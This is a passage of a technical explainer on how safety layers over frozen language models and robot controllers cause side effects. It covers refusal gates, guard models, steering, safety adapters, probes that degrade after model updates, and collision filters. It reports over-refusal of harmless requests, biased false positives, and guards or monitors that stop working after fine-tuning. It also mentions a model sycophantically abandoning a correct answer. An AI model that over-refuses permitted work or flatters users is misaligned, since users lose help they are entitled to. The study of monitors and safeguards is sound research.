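P(base fails) = P(base answer fails and passes) + P(base answer fails and does not pass)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

P(system fails) − P(base fails) = P(replacement fails and is used) − P(base answer fails and does not pass)

If a replacement can never count as a failure, P(replacement fails and is used) is zero, so the failure rate cannot rise. This is true for any gate, even one that blocks answers at random, though a more accurate gate removes more failures.

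Whether a fixed refusal counts as a failure depends on the requirement. It can never violate a ban on explaining how to make a poison, but if the requirement is to answer harmless questions correctly, every refusal of a harmless question is a failure. The same layer can therefore satisfy a safety requirement by construction and break a usefulness requirement, as the pharmacy's guard model did.

Suppose a bank's assistant answers 92 per cent of customers' questions correctly, and its approval requires at least 90 per cent. The bank adds a layer that blocks 3 per cent of the correct answers. The share of questions answered correctly is now

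0.92 × (1 − 0.03) = 0.8924

or 89.24 per cent, which is below the floor. The layer may also block wrong answers, but this doesn't help the score, because a refusal isn't a correct answer either. To stay at 90 per cent, the layer could block at most 1 − 0.90/0.92, or about 2.2 per cent, of the correct answers. The bank could also send blocked questions to a second model. If that model answered half of the wrongly blocked ones correctly, the score would recover to 90.62 per cent.

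Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, tested a layer of this kind on a frozen 3-billion-parameter model. The model answers multiple-choice questions about images, and "none of the above" is always among the options. Some questions are unanswerable, for example because the correct option is missing. A linear probe of the model's logits estimates whether a question is answerable. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the layer replaces the model's answer with "none of the above". Because that answer is right for every unanswerable question and wrong for every answerable one, the layer can lose correct answers only on answerable questions.

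| Threshold | Correct answers lost, out of 5,626 answerable questions | Unanswerable questions handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No layer | – | 54.63% |
| Chosen to lose no correct answers | 0 | 61.94% |
| Chosen to lose at most 0.5% | 8 | 74.05% |
| The probe's default | 298 | 92.16% |

Zhang chose the two stricter thresholds on a separate set of questions. A threshold that loses no correct answers on those questions can still lose some on others. When Zhang repeated the procedure on two other base models, the "no losses" threshold lost 2 correct answers on one and 4 on the other.

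For comparison, retraining the same model with LoRA made 62 correct answers wrong and 41 wrong answers correct. The score fell by only 21 questions out of 5,626, or 0.37 percentage points, although 103 answers had changed between right and wrong. Zhang's layer can't correct a wrong answer to an answerable question, so every correct answer it loses lowers the score.

### Conversations, subgroups, fallbacks and users

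The calculation compares the system with the base model on the same requests, one answer at a time. In a conversation, however, a replaced answer becomes part of the text that the base model reads next, and even small additions to that text can change its answers. In an example from *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly said that the result of a long calculation was smaller than 93.5. It kept to this when the user just asked for a final answer, but switched to the wrong answer when the user first said they were fairly confident that the original one was wrong.

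A refusal and the user's annoyed reply could have a similar effect. Tests of the base model on conversations without such interruptions don't measure how well it answers after one. The failure rate over a whole conversation can rise even if each refusal is harmless in itself.

The problem is worse for agents, systems in which a model carries out a task in many steps. If a layer wrongly blocks 1 per cent of harmless steps and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong block in a harmless 20-step task is 1 − 0.99^20, or 18 per cent. An agent might cancel a customer's old insurance policy before the layer blocks it from buying the new one, leaving the customer worse off than if the agent had done nothing.

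Averages can also hide how a layer treats particular groups. The safety result holds for each request, and so for every group of users, but usefulness has no such protection. Suppose 80 per cent of the bank's customers write in standard English and 20 per cent write in a dialect. The layer blocks 1 per cent of the correct answers to the first group and 11 per cent of those to the second. The overall rate is still 3 per cent. If the base model served both groups equally well, the standard English writers now get correct answers to 91.1 per cent of their questions, and the dialect writers to 81.9 per cent.

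If the fallback is another model, it may fail too. Suppose the base model gives harmful answers to 1 per cent of requests, and the layer catches 60 per cent of these. The layer also sends 5 per cent of all requests, including the ones it catches, to an older, unassessed model, which gives harmful answers to a fifth of them. The system's failure rate is then 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 per cent, up from 1 per cent. The older model's average score on ordinary requests would not have revealed this, because the layer sends it mostly difficult ones. Even a fixed message needs checking, because the pharmacy's crisis line might have changed its number.

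Users may also behave differently once the layer is added. Some will rephrase a blocked request until it gets through. Others may trust the assistant more and bring it riskier questions. The company may also open it to new customers because it now seems safe. If the layer stops three quarters of harmful answers but the requests that provoke them become five times as common, the number of harmful answers rises by a quarter. The calculation is still correct for any fixed set of requests, but a test on last year's requests won't show the increase.

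### Why the same weights can give different answers

Even without a safety layer, a base model may not give the same answer twice. In practice, its answers vary even when an operator sets the "temperature" to 0, which makes the program always take the most probable token instead of choosing one at random.

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives the example of 0.1, 10^20 and −10^20. Adding the two large numbers first gives 0.1, but starting with 0.1 + 10^20 gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its software may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. The answer to one user's question can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server.

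A laboratory asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, which were all the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of the 1,000 responses continued with "Queens, New York" as his birthplace and 8 with "New York City". After the laboratory replaced some of the software with versions that add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. The new versions are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42.

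Numerical precision has a similar effect. BF16 and FP16 are two ways of storing a number in 16 bits, and operators often switch between them when they install a model. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared small models in both formats on the same hardware. Between 49 and 100 per cent of prompts produced different text, depending on the model and benchmark. The outputs usually diverged where the two most probable tokens had almost equal scores, and one changed token then led to a different continuation.

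A model can write different text and still get the same result. On a programming benchmark, one model wrote identical text in both formats for only 26 per cent of the problems, but the two programs both passed or both failed on 98 per cent. On school mathematics, however, 19 per cent of the same model's final answers changed between right and wrong. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) also reports differences when the type or number of GPUs changes, and recommends 32-bit arithmetic for research that others need to reproduce.

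Such changes can affect refusals too. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared answers to the same prompts under different batch conditions. In three small models, automatic scoring suggested that 0.51 per cent of safety results changed, but most of these were scoring errors, such as counting a reworded refusal as a change. A manual check reduced the estimate to 0.16 per cent, which is approximate because one person did the checking. Across 15 models, the rate ranged from zero to 2.39 per cent, and more changes went from compliance to refusal than the other way.

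Kadadekar then reran 55 of the unstable cases. 22 changed again with ordinary serving software, and none changed with software that isn't sensitive to batch size. Kadadekar recommends testing refusals at the batch setting the operator will use.

Batching can also change the base model's outputs. If a guard model blocks some requests before they reach the base model, the remaining batches may be smaller, which may change some of the answers to the requests that get through. A tester who finds a few changed answers after adding a layer should check how much the base model's answers vary under ordinary load without the layer before blaming the layer. If an outside company runs the model, an unannounced change of weights could also be the cause, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes.

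### Measuring the change

The flip rate is a simple measure of changed behaviour. It is the share of cases that go from right to wrong. Suppose a model answers 1,840 of 2,000 questions correctly, and an update makes 60 of those answers wrong and 60 of the wrong answers right. Accuracy is still 92 per cent, but the flip rate is 3.0 per cent of all questions, or 3.3 per cent of those the model used to get right. Zhang divides by all answerable questions, while *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides by the old model's correct answers.

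*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) popularised flips as a measure for language models compressed to save memory. It counted answers that changed from correct to incorrect or the reverse. Accuracy stayed within 2 percentage points of the original, while up to 13.6 per cent of answers flipped. Gains and losses nearly cancelled because models are less sure of their wrong answers, so those change more easily. One compressed version of Llama 2 changed 5.0 per cent of the correct answers and 13.2 per cent of the incorrect ones. Compressed models with many flips also did worse in open-ended conversation, even where their multiple-choice accuracy had held up.

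The flip rate works only for questions with a right answer. It counts a wrong drug dose the same as a wrong capital city. It leaves out changes from one wrong answer to a more dangerous one, and drops in the model's confidence when its answer stays correct.

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, can detect that loss of confidence because it compares probabilities. If p(v) is the base model's probability for token v and q(v) is the new system's, then

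KL = Σ p(v) · log[p(v) / q(v)]

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. In the earlier example, a side network cut the probability of "Sure" from 73 to 18 per cent, which gives a KL divergence of 0.72. Testers usually average the figure over many tokens.

The model's answer can change even when the KL divergence is small. If the probability of "Sure" falls from 73 to 70 per cent, the divergence is 0.0022 and "Sure" is still the most probable token. If it falls from 51 to 49 per cent, the divergence is only 0.0008, but "Sorry" becomes the most probable token, so the answer at temperature 0 begins with "Sorry" instead.

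In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) measured how often the most probable token changed in 802 copies of 19 models, each copy altered by compression or random changes. Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between p(v) and q(v), predicted this rate almost directly. KL divergence was less reliable for comparing results from different models and texts. In 11 per cent of such comparisons, the copy with the lower KL divergence had more changed tokens, against 1 per cent for total variation. The same relation may not hold for a safety layer, which is designed to push the model towards certain answers.

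KL divergence also doesn't show whether a change improved or damaged the model. In *Displacement Is Not Direction*, Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) tested 28 compressed versions of one Qwen model. Across all 28, versions with higher divergence tended to have lower benchmark scores (rank correlation −0.72), but among the 17 closest to the original, the correlation was zero. Divergence still tracked how many answers had changed from right to wrong or wrong to right, but the score depends on how many changed in each direction.

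More encouragingly, *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six models kept their original accuracy as long as the divergence stayed below 0.01. But the changes in that experiment came from noise, which spreads small errors widely, whereas a safety layer may make a large change in a few places. Suppose a layer leaves the base model's predictions unchanged at 999 tokens out of 1,000, but at the remaining one it cuts a word's probability from almost 100 per cent to 0.7 per cent. The divergence at that token is about 5, but the average over all 1,000 is 0.005, which is still below 0.01. *Statistical Inference and Quality Measures of KV Cache Quantisations Inspired by TurboQuant* (2026) makes the same general criticism, that typical cases dominate the average and hide rare but severe ones.

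KL divergence is no use for a layer that substitutes a fixed refusal, because the system gives zero probability to every other answer. The formula then divides by zero, and the result is infinite. Counting blocked and lost answers is more informative.

The software that calculates the divergence can also be wrong. According to *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026), the standard function in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, is least reliable for nearly identical models. For two lightly compressed copies of a Qwen model, the function understated the average divergence by 19.0 and 4.4 per cent, and with one common setting it returned exactly zero for both.

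## What side effects have experiments found?

Layers that act inside the base model can make it worse at tasks unrelated to safety. Guard models and probes avoid that problem, but they can block some users more than others, and they can stop working when developers retrain them or update the base model. Most experiments used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, so they are weaker evidence about the much larger models that leading companies deploy.

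### Steering towards refusal

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tested a refined form of steering on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. A sparse autoencoder is a network that converts a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, called features, nearly all of which are zero for any one token. In this study, it converted 3,072 activations into 24,576 features, with 32 of them active for any one token. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable idea, so that they can strengthen it without disturbing the rest.

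The researchers asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and noted which features were active while it refused. They then strengthened each of these features in turn and chose the one that increased refusals most consistently. In the main tests, they held this feature at the same high value for every prompt.

| Value of the feature | Harmful prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU (general knowledge) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
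|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score 25 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so the model was getting more questions wrong. On MMLU it chose option C far more often than any other. Strengthening an unrelated feature for Western philosophy could lower the scores even more, so the loss doesn't seem to come from a special conflict between safety and ability. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, and its MMLU score fell from 68.0 to 59.1 per cent.

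The obvious reply is to steer only when a prompt looks dangerous, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest themselves. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, built this selectivity into the arithmetic. They replaced the fixed steering vector with one that depends on the activations:

h_new = h + α · Δh

Here Δ is a matrix trained so that Δh is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal vector for harmful ones. Suppose activations have only two numbers, and the second is zero for every harmless prompt in the training sample. A matrix that multiplies the first number by zero and the second by (3, −2) adds nothing to a harmless activation of (4, 0) and adds (3, −2) to a harmful one of (4, 1). With real activations, the researchers treat the directions in which harmless prompts vary least as if there were no variation in them, so harmless prompts still get a small correction,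 and one that is unlike the sample may get a large one.

The results for Llama 3.1 8B show how much the choice of method matters:

| Method | Jailbreaks resisted | Safe questions answered | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 48.0% | 92.4% | 81% |
| Same vector for every prompt | 100% | 4.0% | 65% |
| CAST, which steers above a threshold | 80.6% | 90.0% | 0% |
| AlphaSteer | 91.9% | 91.2% | 84% |

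CAST scored zero on both mathematics benchmarks in all three models tested. Sheng and colleagues think its rule misclassified mathematics problems as dangerous prompts. CAST's own designers might have tuned it better, but the result shows that a gate can fail badly on material nobody included when setting it. AlphaSteer's scores come from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Sheng and colleagues say its effect on larger models is unknown.

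Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn in *REINS* that such tables can mislead. When harmful requests were elaborately disguised, some earlier autoencoder methods appeared safe only because the model's text had broken down. Their method weakens the features that support the harmful answer and strengthens those that support refusal, with an optional gate that leaves other prompts alone. They report that models with 2 and 4 billion parameters largely kept their general ability.

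Benchmarks of knowledge and mathematics cover only part of a model's behaviour. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) listed 67 behaviours, including conciseness, refusal and admitting uncertainty. They steered three models towards each behaviour they could reliably change, and another model scored the answers on all 67. Steering towards each behaviour changed roughly 22 to 33 others. The typical change was 0.20 to 0.25 on a scale from 1 to 4, whereas steering with random vectors changed scores by about 0.007. Much of the change followed a single pattern, in which the model became wordier or terser overall.

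Some researchers check whether a new steering vector resembles the refusal vector, assuming that a dissimilar one won't affect refusals. Ong and colleagues tested three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and found that this check didn't predict the effect on refusals. When a side effect was large, they could use the unsteered model to predict whether it would strengthen or weaken a behaviour, and they were right in 68 to 78 per cent of cases. Such predictions can help a developer decide what to test first, but they are too unreliable to replace testing.

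Other studies found smaller losses in general ability. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering typically changed scores on MMLU and a test of factual recall by less than 5 points, though one score moved by 12. Steering could also make the models easier to jailbreak, so stable benchmark scores don't show that safety is intact. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) covers a larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. One method kept its MMLU score within about 3 points of the original, but another lowered it by 16 points when steering towards honesty, because it also applied its correction to neutral text. Neither method targeted refusal, and the refusal experiments described above all used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

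### Safety adapters next to task adapters

A company may already have a LoRA adapter for its own task, such as programming, and want to add one for safety. With both in place, the calculation becomes

(W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂)x = Wx + B₁(A₁x) + B₂(A₂x)

Each adapter was trained without the other. If both change the same activations, one adapter's correction may partly cancel the other's, and the later layers receive a combination that did not occur in either adapter's training.

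*LoRI* (2025) reports an experiment that merged adapters for language understanding, mathematics, programming and safety. Merging ordinary LoRA adapters directly caused large performance losses, especially in programming and safety. The researchers developed a variant of LoRA designed to reduce this interference. With the best merging method, the new adapters performed almost as well together as each did alone.

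A simpler remedy is to scale the adapters down. In *Audit Before You Merge* (2026), merging four adapters into Llama 3.1 8B cut its GSM8K score from 70.7 to 60.3 per cent, and halving the adapters' corrections brought it back to 70.5 per cent. When the set included a faulty adapter, the loss was 21.7 points, so some apparent interference may come from one bad adapter. Halving a safety adapter's corrections could weaken its protection, which GSM8K, a mathematics test, doesn't measure.

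*Enhancing AI Safety Through the Fusion of Low Rank Adapters* (2025) examines the trade-off in mixing a task adapter with a safety adapter. A mixture of 60 per cent task adapter and 40 per cent safety adapter was best at reducing harmful answers while preserving MMLU scores. With only 30 per cent safety adapter, harmful answers fell moderately, but the balance across all the measures, including whether the model avoided refusing harmless requests, was better.

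When merging a safety adapter with a user's adapter, developers can also delete only the components of the safety adapter that interfere with the user's, as *Jailbreak to Protect* (2026) describes. The merged model scored 8.4 for harmfulness and 77.5 per cent for task accuracy, compared with 18.0 and 63.3 per cent for SafeLoRA, an earlier method. But the researchers had trained the user's adapter in a way that limited how much harmful behaviour it learned, so the safety adapter had less to correct.

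*LoRA on the Go* (2025) reports that harmful interference was not a dominant effect when a program chose suitable adapters for each input, even with 20 merged at a time. The experiments used task adapters on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. This method would suit a safety adapter less well, because the program might leave it out when a dangerous request looks like an ordinary task.

### False positives that fall unevenly

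*How AI Fails* (2025) found that a toxicity classifier gave harmless posts in African American English higher scores than harmless posts in standard American English, and wrongly flagged more of them at every threshold. An operator therefore can't equalise the false-flag rates by moving a single threshold. The study tested a conventional text classifier, so its figures don't carry over to guard models built from language models.

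Part of a gap in false positives between groups can come from the test itself. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), a language model called GLM wrongly flagged 10.4 per cent of non-hateful statements about Black people and at most 3.6 per cent of those about other groups. When the researchers compared sentences that differed only in the group named, the excess shrank to 3.6 percentage points. Eight of GLM's 13 false positives for Black people involved slurs that members of the group have reclaimed, and the benchmark includes such sentences for only some groups. GLM was reacting mainly to the slurs, but people who use them among friends still lose more of their messages than people who don't.

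Safety measures can also affect people whose work involves words that sound harmful or explicit. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that blocklists of sexual vocabulary remove harmless text by sex educators. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, the milder steering setting raised refusals on a set of safe prompts from 21.6 to 36.4 per cent. One of those prompts asks how to "kill" a Python process, an ordinary programming question. These examples suggest which professionals are at risk, but they don't measure a false-positive rate for any profession.

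*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) reports that open guard models with 17 to 30 billion parameters tended to block too much when requests weren't in English. The guards that blocked too little all had fewer than 10 billion parameters. Testing only in English would have missed both problems. Developers could translate requests first or set a threshold for each language, but the researchers didn't test either remedy.

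In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), by contrast, an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard flagged 20 to 31 per cent of harmless cases, and the differences between languages were no larger than chance would produce. The share of implicit hate speech it missed varied much more, from 9 to 24 per cent in nine languages to 63 per cent in Arabic and 77 per cent in Hindi written in Latin letters. If an operator lowered the threshold for Arabic to catch more hate speech, the guard would also flag more harmless Arabic messages. Similar false-positive rates at the present threshold therefore don't mean that the guard works equally well in every language.

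### Guard models that stop guarding

A company may fine-tune a guard model on text from its own field so that it learns the field's vocabulary. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues found that harmless training data can ruin the guard (*When Safety Geometry Collapses*, 2026 AAAI symposium). They fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, then gave each guard 20 harmful prompts.

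| Guard model | Refused before | Refused after fine-tuning | Refused with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian, 2B | 85% | 0% | 75% |
| WildGuard, 7B | 35% | 5% | 20% |
| LlamaGuard-3, 8B | 5% | 15% | 25% |

After fine-tuning, all of Granite Guardian's outputs were incoherent text that neither refused nor complied. The guard's activations for harmful and harmless prompts had formed two separate groups before fine-tuning, but the distance between the groups then fell to practically zero. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a specialised guard stores the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts in a few directions, which is efficient but makes the distinction easy to overwrite. They contrast Granite Guardian's 85-point fall with falls of about 55 points that earlier researchers found in general-purpose models.

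The refusal figures are rough, because each prompt counts for 5 percentage points and the researchers identified refusals by searching the outputs for words that signal one. A guard normally gives a label such as "unsafe" instead, which probably explains why LlamaGuard-3 seemed to refuse only 5 per cent of harmful prompts before fine-tuning and to improve afterwards. Alpaca isn't specialised text, so the experiment only approximates what a hospital or law firm would do.

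A broader test of WildGuard better supports the main finding. After fine-tuning, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 9.2 to 17.1 per cent on four sets of harmful prompts, with LlamaGuard-3 as the judge.

The proposed remedy adds a penalty to what the training tries to minimise:

total loss = task loss + c · safety penalty

Before training, the researchers find the directions in the guard's activations that best separate harmful from harmless prompts. The penalty grows as training moves the activations along these directions, and it is larger for some directions than for others. The number c rises when the task and the penalty pull the weights in opposite directions.

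With the remedy, the success rate of attacks on WildGuard fell to 3.6 per cent, lower than before fine-tuning. But for prompts about physical harm, it rose from zero to 10 per cent. Hossain and colleagues attribute this rise to having too few such prompts in the sample used for the penalty. Their behaviour tests used only harmful prompts, so the repaired guards may block more harmless requests than before. None of the three guards has more than 8 billion parameters. A company can avoid the problem by freezing the guard as well as the base model. If it fine-tunes the guard, it needs to test it again.

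### Several guards at once

Suppose a system has five guards, and each blocks 1 per cent of harmless requests. If their errors are independent, the share of harmless requests that at least one of them blocks is

1 − 0.99^5 = 0.049

or 4.9 per cent. An assessor who checked each guard separately against a limit of 2 per cent would pass all five, although the whole system exceeds the limit.

Guards are independent if an error by one makes an error by another neither more nor less likely. They are not independent if they learned from similar data or react to the same words. The system blocks 1 per cent of harmless requests if all five guards make exactly the same errors, and 5 per cent if their errors never overlap. Independent guards would block about 4.9 per cent of harmless requests, which is close to the worst case.

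Adding guards blocks fewer harmful requests if the guards all miss the same ones. Five guards that each miss 10 per cent of attacks would together miss only 0.001 per cent if their errors were independent, but would still miss 10 per cent if they all missed the same attacks. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* gives a reason to doubt that guards' errors are independent. It compared the verdicts of three guard models with those of a blocklist of sexual words and found Cohen's kappa values from 0.25 to 0.50, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This doesn't show directly how often the guards share errors, but guards that respond to the same vocabulary probably share some.

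Shared sensitivities can also concentrate the errors on a few people. Suppose the guards wrongly block only harmless requests about sexual health, which make up 5 per cent of all harmless requests, and each guard independently blocks a fifth of them. Each guard then blocks 1 per cent of all harmless requests, and together they block 3.4 per cent, less than in the first example. But they block 67 per cent of the harmless requests about sexual health.

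An operator could instead block a request only when at least two of the five guards flag it. If the guards err independently, this cuts the false-positive rate to about 0.1 per cent, but any harmful request that only one guard recognises gets through.

### When the base model changes

A probe or side network is trained on the activations of one model. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, froze the probes and then altered the models. The probes' AUC fell by 0.05 or more in 1.9 per cent of tests after compression and in 43 per cent after LoRA fine-tuning. Probes that detect personal information were the most fragile.

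The damage was nearly identical whether Duan merged the LoRA adapter into the weights or kept it separate. An in-path safety adapter could therefore weaken a probe on the same base model, even if the base model's weights never change. A developer who uses both has to test the probe with the adapter switched on.

The information a probe needs usually survives an update but moves to other directions in the activations. Duan ran the same prompts through the old and new models and fitted a transformation that maps the new activations approximately onto the old ones. Fitting it requires no labelled examples, and it repaired all 111 damaged cases in the repair test. A repair counted as a success if it recovered half of the lost AUC or raised the AUC above 0.70, which is a lenient standard for a safety layer.

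Probes can also be trained on how similar a prompt's activations are to those of fixed reference prompts. According to *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), ordinary probes on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 8 to 10 AUC points after the model was fine-tuned. One version of the similarity-based probe reduced this drop on that model but increased it on a 7-billion-parameter model.

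The AUC measures only whether harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones, so it can miss a failure that users would notice at once. If an update adds 2 to every score, the order and the AUC stay the same, but many harmless prompts may exceed the old threshold. Shire and Kim (2026) looked for this effect in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* by setting probes to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts, then replacing the base models with later public versions.

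The probe's false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 main comparisons. The largest rise, from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent, was between Mistral-7B and its instruction-tuned version, while the AUC fell by only 0.0058. After a later Mistral update, the probe flagged fewer harmless prompts, but the share of harmful prompts it caught also fell, from 74 to 37 per cent. None of the 18 comparisons triggered an alarm under Duan's AUC criteria.

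Choosing a new threshold from stored harmless prompts can correct the false-positive rate with little effort. In the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim tested this, it brought the rate back to within 4 per cent of its target, but the probes then caught only 35 to 72 per cent of harmful prompts. Duan's method of transforming the activations preserved the AUC, but the false-positive rate at the old threshold was often still far from its target.

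These results come from small open models, and Shire and Kim warn that their two groups of updates differ in several ways, so the counts don't show which kind of update is riskiest. Still, even the modest update from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B raised the probe's false-positive rate by a factor of roughly 2.5 to 4.7, although a standard measure of similarity between the two models' activations stayed above 0.99, where 1 means identical. An assessor's approval of a probe or side network therefore covers only the exact base version used in the test. A guard model that reads only text doesn't depend on the base model's activations, but a new base model may write answers unlike any the guard has processed before.

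## Can a mathematical guarantee survive the addition of a layer?

The experiments described so far tested layers on samples of inputs, so they can't show what happens on inputs nobody tried. A formal guarantee is a proof that a property holds for every input in a specified set, as long as certain assumptions are true. For example, a programmer might prove that a dosing calculator never recommends more than 4 grams of paracetamol a day for any adult who weighs between 50 and 150 kilograms, assuming the user enters the weight in kilograms. If the user enters pounds, the proof is still correct but no longer applies.

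### Why proofs about whole language models are weak

Nobody can check every input to a language model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 prompts of 20 tokens. Verification programs instead calculate bounds on how far a network's output can move. According to *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025), these programs work on moderately sized networks but often don't scale to modern language models.

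Andric's own calculation for TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, shows the difficulty. The model consists of 22 blocks in a row. Block i has a constant L_i, which means that moving its input by a distance d moves its output by at most L_i · d. If someone replaces each block with a version whose output differs by at most ε_i, the final outputs differ by at most

Σ ε_i · L_(i+1) · L_(i+2) · … · L_last

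For the five blocks that Andric analysed, L lies between about 160,000 and 600,000. By this formula, an error of 0.002 in the first block could grow to about 6 × 10^18 after passing through only the other four. The largest deviation Andric measured in the whole model was about 2, so the bound is too loose to be useful. It is also not fully proven, because Andric established part of each constant only for a limited region of inputs.

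A proof also needs a property that a program can calculate. There is no formula for "never explains how to make a poison", and even a perfect verifier would need one. Researchers have therefore looked for smaller statements that they can prove.

### Filters that correct a robot's movements

A vision-language-action model controls a robot. It takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on top of the cabinet", and produces a movement command several times a second. Collisions are easier to define than harmful text, because engineers can calculate the distance between two objects. They choose a function h of the robot's position that is positive while the robot is clear of an obstacle and negative if the two overlap. A filter then takes the base model's command, u_base, and finds the command u that solves

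minimise ‖u − u_base‖²

subject to dh/dt ≥ −α · h

The safety layer outputs the command nearest to the base model's that keeps the rate of change of h at or above −αh, where α is a positive number that the engineers set. The function h is a control barrier function if the robot always has a command that meets this constraint.

Suppose a gripper moves straight towards a bottle, h is the distance between them and α is 10 per second. The gripper's speed can't exceed 10h, which is 0.5 metres per second at 5 centimetres and 0.1 at 1 centimetre. If the base model outputs a speed of 0.3 metres per second, the filter does nothing until the gripper is 3 centimetres away, then slows it progressively. At the highest permitted speed, a distance of h₀ shrinks to h₀ · e^(−10t) after t seconds, which never reaches zero.

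*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds such a filter to an existing robot model, π0.5, without retraining it. A separate vision-language model names the object most likely to be in the way, and a detector and depth cameras locate it. Software encloses the obstacle and the gripper in ellipsoids (stretched spheres) and uses the distance between them as h. The researchers prove that the gripper never hits the obstacle if the two start apart, the system has identified the right obstacle, and the ellipsoids completely enclose both objects. The proof also needs an equation for the robot's motion, which in the simulations assumes that the gripper's velocity is exactly 0.2 times the command.

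In 1,600 simulated episodes, the filter raised the share of episodes without a collision from 17.1 to 68.9 per cent. The robot still hit something in the other 31 per cent, despite the proof. Hu and colleagues attribute these collisions to false assumptions, not to an error in the mathematics. Sometimes the system picked the wrong obstacle or put it in the wrong place. To remove stray measurements, the software also discards the 20 per cent of points farthest from the obstacle's centre, which can cut off part of the obstacle. The proof covers only the gripper, so the rest of the arm could still hit things.

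Later filters cover more of the robot. *VLA-Stem* (2026) compares several safety mechanisms on the same fixed base model, including a version of this filter that also covers five links of the arm. *VLPSA* (2026) describes a filter that covers the whole body, also without retraining the base model. The filter maps occupied space using depth-sensor readings and the robot's own position, so its guarantee still depends on the sensors.

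Some filters also relax the constraint. The standard formula in *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) includes a slack variable, an extra number that lets the program break the constraint when necessary. The program can then always find a command, but the proof fails whenever the slack isn't zero.

A robot that avoids collisions may still fail at its task. Hu and colleagues found that average task success rose from 57.8 to 67.5 per cent, partly because the robot no longer knocked over objects that then got in its way. On the longest tasks, however, success fell from 54.3 to 46.3 per cent.

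Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, found a larger drop in task success on a real robot arm. They placed an obstacle on the direct path and ran each test 20 times. Adding a filter reduced collisions from every run to none, but π0.5's success rate at closing a drawer fell from 45 to 5 per cent. The success rate of a second base model, GR00T N1.5, fell from 70 to 40 per cent on the same task, though it rose slightly with the filter when the task was putting a sponge in a basket.

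The filter had pushed the arm into positions that were rare in the base model's training, where its commands were unreliable. A refusal can change the rest of a conversation in a similar way. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the base models on demonstrations that followed more varied paths, the filtered robots completed 65 to 90 per cent of runs without a collision. Fine-tuning changes the base model's weights, so a developer who wants to keep the base frozen can't use this remedy. It also didn't remove the need for a filter. Without one, the retrained π0.5 avoided collisions in 65 to 80 per cent of runs, and in 35 to 50 per cent when the obstacles differed from those in training.

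These filters are hard to apply to chatbots. The proof requires a measure of how far the system is from danger and an equation that predicts how each action changes that distance, and text has no agreed equivalent of either. The filters are more useful when a language model controls something measurable, such as a machine's speed or the size of a payment.

### Certified limits on weight changes

Merging a LoRA adapter changes a model's weights, so any proof about the original network doesn't automatically apply to the merged one. Incremental verification can save work by reusing parts of the old proof. A verification program often splits a set of inputs into many cases and proves each one separately. After a small change to the weights, it can start from the old list of cases instead of searching for a new one. It still has to check every case on the new network, so the method doesn't make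 large language models much easier to verify.

Another way is to prove in advance which weight changes are safe. InterContiNet, a method from 2022, starts with a wide range for every weight and narrows the ranges until the network meets an accuracy requirement. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, look for the largest such region instead. If T is a region of weight settings that contains the current one, they try to solve

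maximise size(T)

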